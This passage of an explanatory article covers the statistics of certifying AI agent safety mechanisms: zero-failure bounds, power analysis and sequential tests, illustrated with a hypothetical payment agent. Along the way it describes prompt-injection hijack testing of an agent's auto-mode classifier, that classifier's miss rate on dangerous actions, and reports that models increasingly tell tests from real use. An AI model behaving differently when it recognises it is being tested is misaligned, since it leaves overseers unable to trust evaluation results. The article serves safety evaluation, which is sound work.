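# How much evidence is enough to show that an AI agent safety mechanism works

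## What it means to certify an agent safety mechanism

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a language model like the one behind ChatGPT, that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as writing text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that use tools and interact with their environment, for instance by creating files or acting on websites, "to pursue goals with little to no human oversight". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents. To be included, a system had to be able to make consequential decisions without constant input from the user, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions. Because agents can change things outside the conversation, they can do harm directly, for instance by deleting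 a database or sending money, whereas a chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its answer.

A safety mechanism is anything that developers add to an agent or its surroundings to make harmful actions rarer. They can train the model to refuse certain actions, filter the web pages it reads for planted instructions, or hold each risky action until a person or another program approves it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers both kinds of approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who had to approve commands one by one accepted 93% of them, and over time stopped paying close attention. "Auto mode" instead uses a classifier, a second model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action and blocks actions the user has not authorised.

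Payment agents may go the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a product that lets agents buy things for users, with the user's approval and a security check for every purchase. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) covered an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Visa, under which users would also set spending caps and restrict the merchants an agent can pay. Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) predicts that approval of every purchase will not last, because an agent that needs it is only a faster checkout button. If so, automatic checks will have to catch the errors that people are now supposed to catch, and someone will have to show that the checks work.

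To certify a mechanism is to state, based on evidence, that it meets a standard. There is no settled standard for agents yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes numerous types of guardrail for agents but a general lack of standardised safety practices. NIST, the US standards agency, has only begun work on the subject, with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. For now, readers have to check what a certifier means by "certified".

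### Defining a severe failure

A failure rate depends on what the testers count as a failure. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter grader, who also flags borderline cases, will find a higher harm rate in the same model. Testers therefore have to define failure before the test. Otherwise, a team that reviews five awkward transcripts afterwards can easily persuade itself that two of them were not failures.

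Evaluations of programming agents can borrow from an existing harm scale. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine, which anyone can undo, scores 0. Deleting rows from a database that a live product relies on scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Anthropic used a separate scale to record how explicitly the user had asked for the action, since a deletion that the user ordered does not count as the agent's failure.

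Payments are harder to grade. Wagman imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly drops the checked bags. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. A team that defined severe failure as fraud would count none of these as severe failures, but a team that defined it as a large, irrecoverable payment against the user's wishes would probably count the flights. The second definition is closer to the general meaning of a severe failure, which is an agent action whose harm is large or hard to reverse.

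### A payment agent with a clean test

Suppose a company has built an agent that pays bills and buys supplies for small businesses. Before launch, its engineers test the agent in a simulation with fake merchants and a fake bank. They make 500 runs, each a complete attempt at one task, and 5 end in a severe failure. Then they switch on an approval check, which inspects each payment before it goes out, and see no severe failures in another 500 runs. Someone on the team writes on a slide that the check eliminates severe failures.

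Trajectory Labs, an outside tester hired by Anthropic, tried 72 scenarios in which text on a web page or in a file attempts to hijack the agent. It ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves, because auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

The sentence on the slide runs together at least three claims:

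- A reduction claim: in this simulation, severe failures are rarer with the check than without it.
- A limit claim: with the check on, the rate of severe failures in situations like the simulated ones is below some stated figure, say 1 in 1,000.
- An acceptability claim: the agent, with its check, is safe enough to handle customers' real money.

"Eliminates" goes further than any of them, since it sets the limit at zero and quietly extends it to the real world.

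### What each claim needs

To support a reduction claim, the engineers must run the agent with and without the check on the same mix of tasks. The runs without the check must produce enough failures to distinguish a drop from chance, and a statistical test can show whether 5 failures against 0 is enough. A limit claim depends only on the runs with the check on, and 500 of those with no failures are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

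A developer can have good evidence for one of these and poor evidence for the other. Kaur gives the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests that developers use to test whether models refuse. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and a new version halves that rate. A comparison on AdvBench would detect the improvement only 22.6% of the time. But a model with a 1% rate would give no harmful answers to the 520 requests only 0.5% of the time, so a test with no harmful answers is strong evidence that the rate is below 1%.

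The Trajectory Labs test is lopsided in a similar way. Without any permission checks, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models 0.09% of the time on average, which is less than one success per 720 attempts. The clean result with auto mode on supports a limit on how often such attacks work, but it is little evidence that auto mode lowered the rate, because the rate was already near zero. Anthropic had a better experiment for testing auto mode's effect, in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of the commands and auto mode blocked 937.

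Even a well-supported limit on a system's failure rate can be wrong. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical procedure for certifying AI systems, states that there is always some chance that the true failure rate exceeds the certified one, and that regulators and courts will have to accommodate this. At 95% confidence, a system whose true failure rate is just above the limit can still pass up to 5% of the time.

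The acceptability claim is different because more runs of the same simulation cannot establish it. Bengio and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe in a given operational context", and both "acceptably" and "context" need evidence from outside the test. To see why context does, suppose the approval check misses every invoice on which a fraudster has replaced the supplier's bank details, and the simulation contains no such invoices. The agent would still pay the first such invoice it received in real use, whether it had completed 500 clean runs or 500,000. Kaur argues more generally that if the harmful behaviour occurs only in situations that almost never appear in the test but almost always appear in real use, a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Setting a limit requires adding and defending an assumption that links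 the test to real use.

Certifiers do not always state that assumption. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for agents, warns that these certificates hold only under assumptions about the model of the task and about transferring the result to a new setting, and that audits do not test these assumptions. Unlike an ordinary product, an agent may also behave differently in the simulation because it recognizes that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

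### The basic vocabulary

Without the check, the payment agent failed in 5 of 500 runs, a rate of 1%. If the engineers repeated the runs, they might well see 3 failures, or 8. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the study were repeated many times, at least 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true rate. For 5 failures in 500 independent runs, the interval is about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the unprotected agent's true failure rate could be about a third of the observed rate or more than twice it.

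An approval check can err by blocking a legitimate payment (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one through (a false negative). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. In Anthropic's measurements, an early version of auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 dangerous ones that the agent had attempted in real sessions.

The payment company's figures don't measure false positives. A check that refused every payment would also have 0 severe failures in 500 runs. If the agent goes wrong in about 1% of runs, that check would ruin about 495 runs that would have gone fine without it. The figures also provide less evidence about false negatives than they seem to. At the same 1% rate, the company's check faced only about 5 dangerous payments, so "0 in 500" means it caught all 5 or so. A check that misses 17% of dangerous payments would do that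 about 40% of the time.

Statisticians also use "false positive" and "false negative" to describe the conclusions of a study. A false positive is concluding that a useless check works, and a false negative is concluding that a useful check makes no difference. Kaur uses a separate term, false certification, for a test that finds no failures although the true failure rate is unacceptable.

Effect size is the amount by which the check changes the failure rate. The payment agent's observed rate fell from 1% to 0%, an absolute reduction of 1 percentage point and a relative reduction of 100%. Presentations tend to report the relative figure, which is useful for comparing mechanisms but does not show how much harm is at stake. Halving a rate of 1% prevents 5,000 failures in every million runs, whereas halving a rate of 1 in 10,000 prevents 50.

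### Why volume matters

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of runs. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million runs produce about 100 failures. Yet by Kaur's figures, an agent with that rate would pass a small test of 520 independent runs without a failure about 95% of the time.

The gap between the number of test cases and the number of uses is often far wider than this. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that evaluations may cover thousands of examples while a deployed model might process billions of queries a day, so an attack that looks ineffective in testing may work on the millionth attempt. Agent payments are heading for a similar scale. Visa handles more than 300 billion transactions a year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. If agents made one in a thousand of those,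 a severe failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 severe failures a year.

The same failure rate poses a much smaller risk to a single customer. The chance of at least one failure in N independent runs at rate p is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A small firm whose agent makes 2,000 payments a year would have about an 18% chance of a severe failure in any given year, and would have one every five years on average. The firm might reasonably accept that, but the company that runs the agent for thousands of such firms will deal with failures every week.

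### Why no single number of runs is enough

How low the failure rate must be depends on this exposure and on what each failure costs. At 1 in 10,000, a mistake that costs $50 adds half a cent to the average payment. An irrecoverable transfer of $50,000 adds $5, which would ruin many payment businesses even if the losses were spread evenly across customers. In practice, each loss falls entirely on one customer. The acceptable rate also depends on what the mechanism replaces. Anthropic described its 17% miss rate as a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission prompts, and as arguably a step back for users who had been carefully reviewing every action.

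Kaur turns this into a rule for how much evidence to demand. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. To minimize expected loss, a decision-maker should release the system only once the odds that it is unsafe are 1/L or lower. Someone who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release ten times as bad as a needless delay therefore needs a test result that cuts the odds tenfold. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, this takes 458 independent runs without a failure. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 4,602. When L is 100, the two requirements rise to 915 and 9,204.

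So the payment company's 500 clean runs would satisfy a cautious buyer who worries about a 1% failure rate, at least on the simulated tasks. A buyer who weighs the costs the same way but handles enough money to worry about a 0.1% failure rate would need about nine times as much testing.

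## What a test with no failures proves

The payment company saw no failures in 500 runs, but the true failure rate is almost certainly above zero. The engineers can calculate the highest rate that is still compatible with this result.

### The rule of three

Call the true failure rate p and the number of runs n. Each run has a probability of 1 − p of ending without a failure, so if the runs are independent, the probability that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, 500 runs would all be clean only 0.7% of the time, so the clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. At 0.1% they would all be clean 61% of the time, so the result barely counts against that rate. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have exactly a 5% chance of happening:

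(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives the exact bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.597% for 500 runs. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, is easy to calculate mentally. For 500 runs it gives 0.6%, or about 6,000 failures in a million runs. The true number could also be 600 or 6, and 500 runs are too few to distinguish these. If the runs resemble one another, as runs of the same scenario usually do, the real bound is higher.

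The shortcut gives an upper limit that is slightly too high, but the difference matters only in small tests. For 20 runs it gives 15%, while the exact limit is 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports that its evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 components and gives the upper limit as 13.9%. It counts this as confirming safety only because the limit is below a 20% tolerance fixed in advance.

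Medicine faced the same problem much earlier, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule of three for doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* By 1995, surgeons were quickly taking up keyhole operations and reporting series of patients with no deaths or even no complications. That year, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues collected well-known reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gallbladder. None of the reports mentioned an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. Using the rule of three, they found that the upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 in the largest series to 12 in 100 in the smallest, which implies about 25 patients. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one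 such series.

Even when an upper limit on the failure rate is correct, a later set of runs can fail more often than that limit. At a true rate of 0.6%, another 500 runs would produce 3 failures on average, but more than 3 about 35% of the time. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that people have wrongly used 3 as a reasonable upper limit on the number of future events.

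Adding the upper bounds for separate kinds of failure also gives too high a bound on the total risk. Suppose the engineers track ten kinds of severe failure and see none of them in the same 500 runs. The upper bound for each kind is 0.6%, and the bound for all ten together is also 0.6%, because the runs contained no severe failure of any kind. Adding the ten separate bounds would give 6%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general criticism that combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the analysts' chosen 5% level implies.

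Published bounds can also differ because some authors give the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, rather than a one-sided 95% bound. A University of York statistics note, *single event*, calculates the limit for zero events this way. For 500 clean runs, that raises the bound from 0.60% to 0.74%. Either convention is fine for a limit claim, as long as the report names it.

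### When the test finds a failure or two

The textbook confidence interval, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate, is unreliable when failures are absent or rare. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. If one of the 500 protected runs had ended in a severe failure, the formula would have given a one-sided upper limit of 0.53%, which is lower than the exact limit for no failures. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) therefore advises clinical researchers to use the exact binomial distribution whenever the count of adverse events is zero or small.

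Clopper and Pearson worked out the exact method in 1934. It extends the reasoning behind the rule of three by asking which failure rate would give a result at least this good 5% of the time. After one failure, "at least this good" means no failures or one, so the equation has a second term:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

If one of 500 runs fails, the observed failure rate is 0.2%, but the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 0.95%, more than half again as high as the 0.6% limit after no failures. Two failures raise the limit to 1.25%. For n runs, the limit is roughly 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. A test designed from the start to allow one failure would need about 790 runs to support the 0.6% limit.

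*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the method to plan tests of policies that software has learned by trial and error. About 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show at 90% confidence that a policy fails less than 5% of the time. One failure raises the number to 77. The number grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit, so certifying a mechanism that only just meets its limit takes a very large number of episodes.

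### How many clean runs a limit takes

A team that has chosen a limit can use the same equation to calculate, before testing, how many clean runs it needs. Kaur gives the numbers in the middle column below. The last column shows how often a system that fails at exactly the stated rate would complete the payment company's 500-run test without a failure.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | Chance of a clean 500-run test at that rate |
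|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many runs. The company's test would almost always catch an agent that fails once in 100 payments, but would usually miss one that fails once in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to hours of driving or operation without a failure, with hours in place of runs.

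Most current public tests of language models are in the upper half of the table. The largest of the eight suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 items, and a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would complete it without a failure about 12% of the time. For StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the chance is 73%.

All of this covers only failures that the grader counts. A team can also ask how likely the next session is to show a kind of failure it has not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on that probability. To test the bound, the paper treats 4,961 sessions from the SWE-Chat data set as the full population and draws 3,000 of them at random, repeating this 1,000 times. Because the paper assigns every session to a failure mode in advance, it can calculate the true probability of the unseen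 modes at each step and compare it with the bound.

### What prior knowledge adds

The 95% bound means that a system with a failure rate above 0.6% would pass the test less than 5% of the time. To get the probability that the failure rate is below 0.6%, which the bound doesn't give, an analyst has to use Bayesian inference. This method starts from a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results.

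Beta distributions are the most convenient priors for failure rates. A Beta(a, b) prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen a failures in a + b runs, and after n more runs without a failure it becomes Beta(a, b + n). Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The Bayesian 95% bound is then about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three.

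Statisticians consider several priors neutral besides the uniform one. One common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which lowers the bound for 500 clean runs from 0.60% to 0.38% with no new evidence. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, found that neutral priors distort the results most when there are few observed events. Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior among the neutral candidates. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that if supposedly neutral priors disagree this much, the analysis is not objective, and analysts would do better to use what they know. A uniform prior gives even odds that the failure rate is above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a product close to release.

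Winkler and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000. None of the first 167 patients given a new contrast agent reacts. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. Suppose that, before the new agent was used, an expert expected it to be about as risky as the old one and was 95% sure that its risk was less than five times as high. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits those beliefs. After 167 patients with no reactions, the expected risk is 0.022% and the 95% bound is 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues then varied the strength of the prior from the equivalent of 1 patient to 5,000, and the bound never rose above 0.4%.

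That works because radiologists had long experience with a similar product. The payment company has much less to go on. Suppose one engineer starts from Beta(1, 99), which has a mean failure rate of 1% and is equivalent to 100 runs of experience. After the test, that engineer's bound is 0.5%. A more optimistic colleague starts from Beta(1, 999), with a mean of 0.1%, and gets a bound of 0.2%. But the colleague's prior is equivalent to 1,000 runs and the test had only 500, so two thirds of the evidence behind the lower bound is the colleague's opinion. An informative prior is reasonable when other people can examine where it came from. When a developer certifies its own product, the prior needs at least as much scrutiny as the test.

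Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious bound can mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. They became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) explain that taking the false-positive rate to be 0 in 13,000 would make the diagnosis certain. The rule of three allows a rate of up to 3 in 13,000. Since the disorder affects only about 1 baby in 250,000, that upper bound gives a probability of just under 2% that Casey had it. With an informative prior and the expected false-positive rate in place of the upper bound, the probability is 5.3%. The cautious bound therefore made the disorder look about a third as likely as it should have. A company would make the same mistake if a monitor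 that had never raised a false alarm flagged a payment, and staff dismissed the warning by assuming the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the monitor's record.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* points out that a Bayesian bound, unlike a confidence bound, does not limit how often the procedure errs at each possible true rate. The paper's example is a test by Phuong and colleagues (2024) of whether two Gemini models could carry out a dangerous task with four milestones. The testers started each model ten times from a prepared state at each milestone, and it failed all 40 times. Using uniform priors and multiplying the probabilities of the four steps, Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task in one trial below 1 in 2,700. If 40 complete runs had all failed, the rule of three would have given a much weaker upper bound of about 7%.

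*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* then used the same record to calculate how many attempts at individual milestones a model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the number is at least 169 if every failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. The very low figure for a single trial is therefore a poor guide to how likely an agent is to complete the task when it can save its work and try again.

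### Why clean results say little about very rare harm

Kaur's release rule weighs an unacceptable failure rate against an acceptable one half as high. A test result is worth as much as it changes the odds between the two. After n clean runs, the odds that the system is unsafe shrink by this factor, called the likelihood ratio:

[(1 − unacceptable rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio for the payment company's 500 clean runs is 0.08, so the odds that the system is unsafe fall about twelvefold. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.78 and the odds fall by about 22%. At 0.01% and 0.005%, they fall by only 2.5%. Failures this rare would probably not have shown up in 500 runs of either system, so their absence is very weak evidence of safety.

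Kaur's rule allows release only if the likelihood ratio is at most 1/(L × O), where L is the loss ratio introduced earlier and O is the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. With even odds and L = 10, that meant 458 clean runs for a 1% rate. A buyer who initially thinks the system is four times as likely to be unsafe as safe needs 733, while a developer who is 90% sure it is safe needs only 21. The formula is sound for one person's decision, but if a regulator lets developers choose their own odds, some will submit very short tests.

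Kaur also asks when one failure is stronger evidence than no failures. In a test with 520 prompts, an unacceptable failure rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, no failures multiply the odds of "unsafe" by 0.77, and one failure multiplies them by 1.54. On a logarithmic scale, one failure is 1.7 times as strong as no failures. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is still half that, one failure is about 266 times as strong, because it roughly doubles the odds while no failures leave them almost unchanged. With the same ratio between the rates, the two results are equally strong at an unacceptable rate of about ln 2 / n, which is 0.14%, or 1 in 720, for a 500-run test, and one failure is stronger at any lower rate.

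Above that rate, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than one observed harm, and Kaur says it is 1.4 times as strong at a 1% rate. Both results favour the safer system at that rate. In 520 answers, a model with a 1% rate would produce about 5 harmful ones and a model with a 0.5% rate would produce about 2 or 3, so a single harmful answer is closer to what the safer model would produce.

The comparison also depends heavily on what failure rate is acceptable. Suppose the payment company would tolerate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and is worried about 1 in 1,000. A single failure in 500 runs then multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by about 61, while a clean result reduces them by only 39%. For severe failures, this example seems more realistic than one where the acceptable rate is half the feared one, because the acceptable rate is often far lower than that.

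Kaur also argues that below some failure rate, no affordable test with a fixed set of prompts can provide useful evidence of safety. If the test is limited to 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that a system is unsafe when the rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur calls this an impossibility theorem, but it depends on the assumed budget. A developer that can afford a million independent runs lowers the threshold tenfold.

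Kaur thinks a better way past the boundary is to make each test better at distinguishing safe systems from unsafe ones. If expert attackers' campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A passive test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the attackers succeeded against 85% of safe systems instead of 10%, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than that one. Attackers therefore need to know how often they succeed against both kinds of system, which means practising on a reference model with a known weakness. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answer to the previous one.

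Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security firm that stands to benefit from the conclusion that expert attacks are worth more than long lists of prompts. The calculations do not depend on that interest, since recomputing them from the formulas gives the same figures. However, Kaur chose the 90% and 10% success rates for illustration, and real attackers may discriminate much less well.

### Stopping a test early

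So far the number of runs has been fixed in advance. In practice, engineers watch results as they arrive and are naturally inclined to stop when the results look good. Suppose the payment company wants to show that its agent's failure rate is below 1%. It plans to certify the agent after 299 clean runs. If it has seen one failure by then, it will continue to 473 runs, and if it has seen two by that point, to 628. Each stage is a valid 95% test on its own, but an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% now has three chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 9%. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns more generally that applying a fixed-size test repeatedly and stopping at the first favourable result produces too many false positives.

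A sequential test avoids this by setting its stopping rule in advance. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, applies one to the claim that an AI system's rate of some dangerous behaviour is below a threshold. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running likelihood ratio and stops as soon as the evidence for or against the claim is strong enough.

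For the payment agent, the engineers might compare an unacceptable failure rate of 1% with a good one of 0.1%, and accept a 5% chance of wrongly certifying the agent and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. They track a likelihood ratio, which starts at 1 and rises as the results favour the good rate. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each severe failure divides it by 10. They certify the agent if the ratio reaches 19 and reject it if the ratio falls to 1/19. With no failures, they can certify after 326 runs. One failure adds about 255 runs, and two failures in the first 185 runs lead to rejection.

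The fixed-size test with the same protection against both errors takes 628 runs and allows up to two failures. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.1%, the sequential test takes roughly 400 runs on average, about a third fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

However, no stopping rule can certify an agent in fewer runs than the table requires. An agent with a 1% failure rate completes 298 runs without a failure slightly more than 5% of the time, so a rule that certified after 298 clean runs would pass such an agent too often. The sequential test saves runs compared with a fixed test that tolerates a few failures. Tolerating some failures is useful because a zero-failure test often rejects good systems. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would fail the 299-run version 26% of the time.

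Some newer methods remain valid even if the testers stop whenever they like. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* describes them as betting. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the system is unsafe, at odds that would make no profit on average if the claim were true. In that case, the tester would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the claim is false. With the payment agent's two rates, this takes 332 clean runs instead of 299, but the engineers can look at the results as often as they want.

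Testing for several dangers at once makes a wrong pass more likely. If the company runs a separate test for each of ten kinds of failure, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, it could easily pass at least one that it should fail. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% among the ten tests, so showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 528 clean runs for each kind of failure instead of 299. They also apply their methods to published evaluations and find that several widely cited reports of models lacking a capability were based on too few trials for the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims.

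## How many runs it takes to show that a mechanism reduces failures

To show that the approval check reduces severe failures, the payment company has to compare the failure rates with and without it. That usually takes far more runs than showing that a single rate is below some limit. For example, 299 runs without a failure are enough to show that an agent's failure rate is below 1%. Kaur calculates that to reliably detect a halving of a 1% rate, the engineers would need about 3,679 runs with the check and another 3,679 without it.

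### Planning the comparison

Researchers get such figures from a power analysis, which they should do before collecting any data. It has four inputs:

- The baseline rate, p₁, is how often the agent fails without the check. Suppose it is 1%.
- The smallest effect worth detecting sets the rate with the check, p₂. If the engineers would still want a check that only halved the failures, p₂ is 0.5%.
- The false positive rate is the chance they accept of concluding that a useless check works. The convention is 5%.
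- Power is the chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it is real. The convention is 80%, which leaves a one in five chance of missing it.

The number of runs in each arm of the study (one arm with the check, one without) is then:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two z values come from the normal distribution. For a one-sided 5% test, z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.842, so the squared sum is about 6.18. The term in square brackets measures how much the results of individual runs vary, and equals 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875. Dividing that by the squared difference, 0.000025, gives 595, and multiplying by the squared sum gives Kaur's 3,679. This one-sided test can only show that the check lowers the failure rate. A two-sided test, which could also show that the check raises it, needs about 4,670 runs per arm.

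An effect half as large takes roughly four times as many runs to detect, because the formula squares the difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives an example from capability testing, in which researchers need to repeat a benchmark about 9 times per agent to detect a 2-point improvement in score and about 36 times to detect a 1-point improvement. The table gives approximate runs per arm for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

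| Failure rate without the mechanism | Mechanism removes 20% of failures | Mechanism removes 50% | Mechanism removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,500 | 340 | 80 |
| 1% | 27,600 | 3,700 | 830 |
| 0.1% | 278,000 | 37,000 | 8,400 |

Each row takes about ten times as many runs as the one above, but the expected number of failures hardly changes. At a 1% baseline, 3,679 runs per arm should produce about 37 failures without the check and 18 with it, and 37,000 runs per arm should produce the same numbers at a 0.1% baseline. So detecting a halving of the failure rate takes about 55 failures across both arms, however many runs that requires.

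Setting a target number of failures, rather than runs, helps when the baseline failure rate is uncertain. The company's 5 failures in 500 unprotected runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. The formula gives 12,300 runs per arm at the lowest of those rates and 1,600 at the highest. The engineers could instead decide in advance to keep running both arms equally until they have seen 55 failures in total.

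An early result is an even worse guide to the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014) warn in *Beyond Power Calculations* that preliminary estimates usually come from small samples, and that the ones that look interesting probably overstate the effect. If the engineers took their result at face value and planned for a drop from 1% to zero, the formula would give only about 610 runs per arm. If the check actually halves failures, a study of that size would detect the effect about a quarter of the time at best.

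The formula also becomes unreliable when very few failures are expected in one arm. With a 1% baseline and a check that removes 90% of failures, 832 runs per arm should produce about 8 failures without the check and fewer than 1 with it. Adding up the exact probabilities of the possible outcomes shows that Fisher's exact test, the usual test for small counts, would detect this effect about 75% of the time instead of 80%. Reaching 80% takes about 920 runs per arm. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents that do security work, used the same method to check its sample size.

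### Five failures against none

The company saw 5 failures in 500 runs without the check and none in 500 runs with it. Fisher's test gives a p-value, which is the probability that five failures would split at least this unevenly between the two arms if the check had no effect. Each failure would then be about equally likely to fall in either arm, so the chance of all five falling in the arm without the check is about (1/2)^5, or 3.1%. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, with all five in the arm with the check, which gives a p-value of 0.06. This is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance.

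The result would pass a one-sided test, but the company can rely on that test only if it chose it before seeing the data. The verdict could also easily have changed, since one more failure in the unprotected arm would have lowered the two-sided p-value to 0.03. A single failure in the protected arm would have raised it to 0.22.

Fisher's test is strict when the numbers are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of thousands of small evaluations, in which intervals based on the test were wider than necessary. It recommends Bayesian intervals with uniform priors. For the payment company, that method gives a 98.5% probability that the check lowers the failure rate by any amount. This is decent evidence for a reduction, if one accepts the prior, but the claim on the slide was "eliminates", so the size of the reduction matters too.

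The confidence intervals are wide, so the company knows little about the size of the effect. A method suited to small counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 2.3 percentage points for the absolute reduction. The textbook formula gives a narrower interval, 0.1 to 1.9 points, but it is unreliable when one arm has no failures. For the relative effect, the exact interval corresponding to Fisher's test runs from total elimination of failures to a 9% increase.

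An arm with no failures is also more likely than it seems. A check that only halves the failure rate would get through 500 runs without a failure about 8% of the time.

### Running the same scenarios with and without the check

Instead of using separate samples for the two arms, the engineers could run every scenario twice, once with the check and once without. They would then look only at the pairs in which exactly one run failed. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, can show whether the unprotected run was the one that failed more often than chance would explain. This way, difficult scenarios cannot distort the comparison by ending up mostly in one arm.

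Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of pairs this takes. It is the earlier formula with one term subtracted from the square bracket:

2ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

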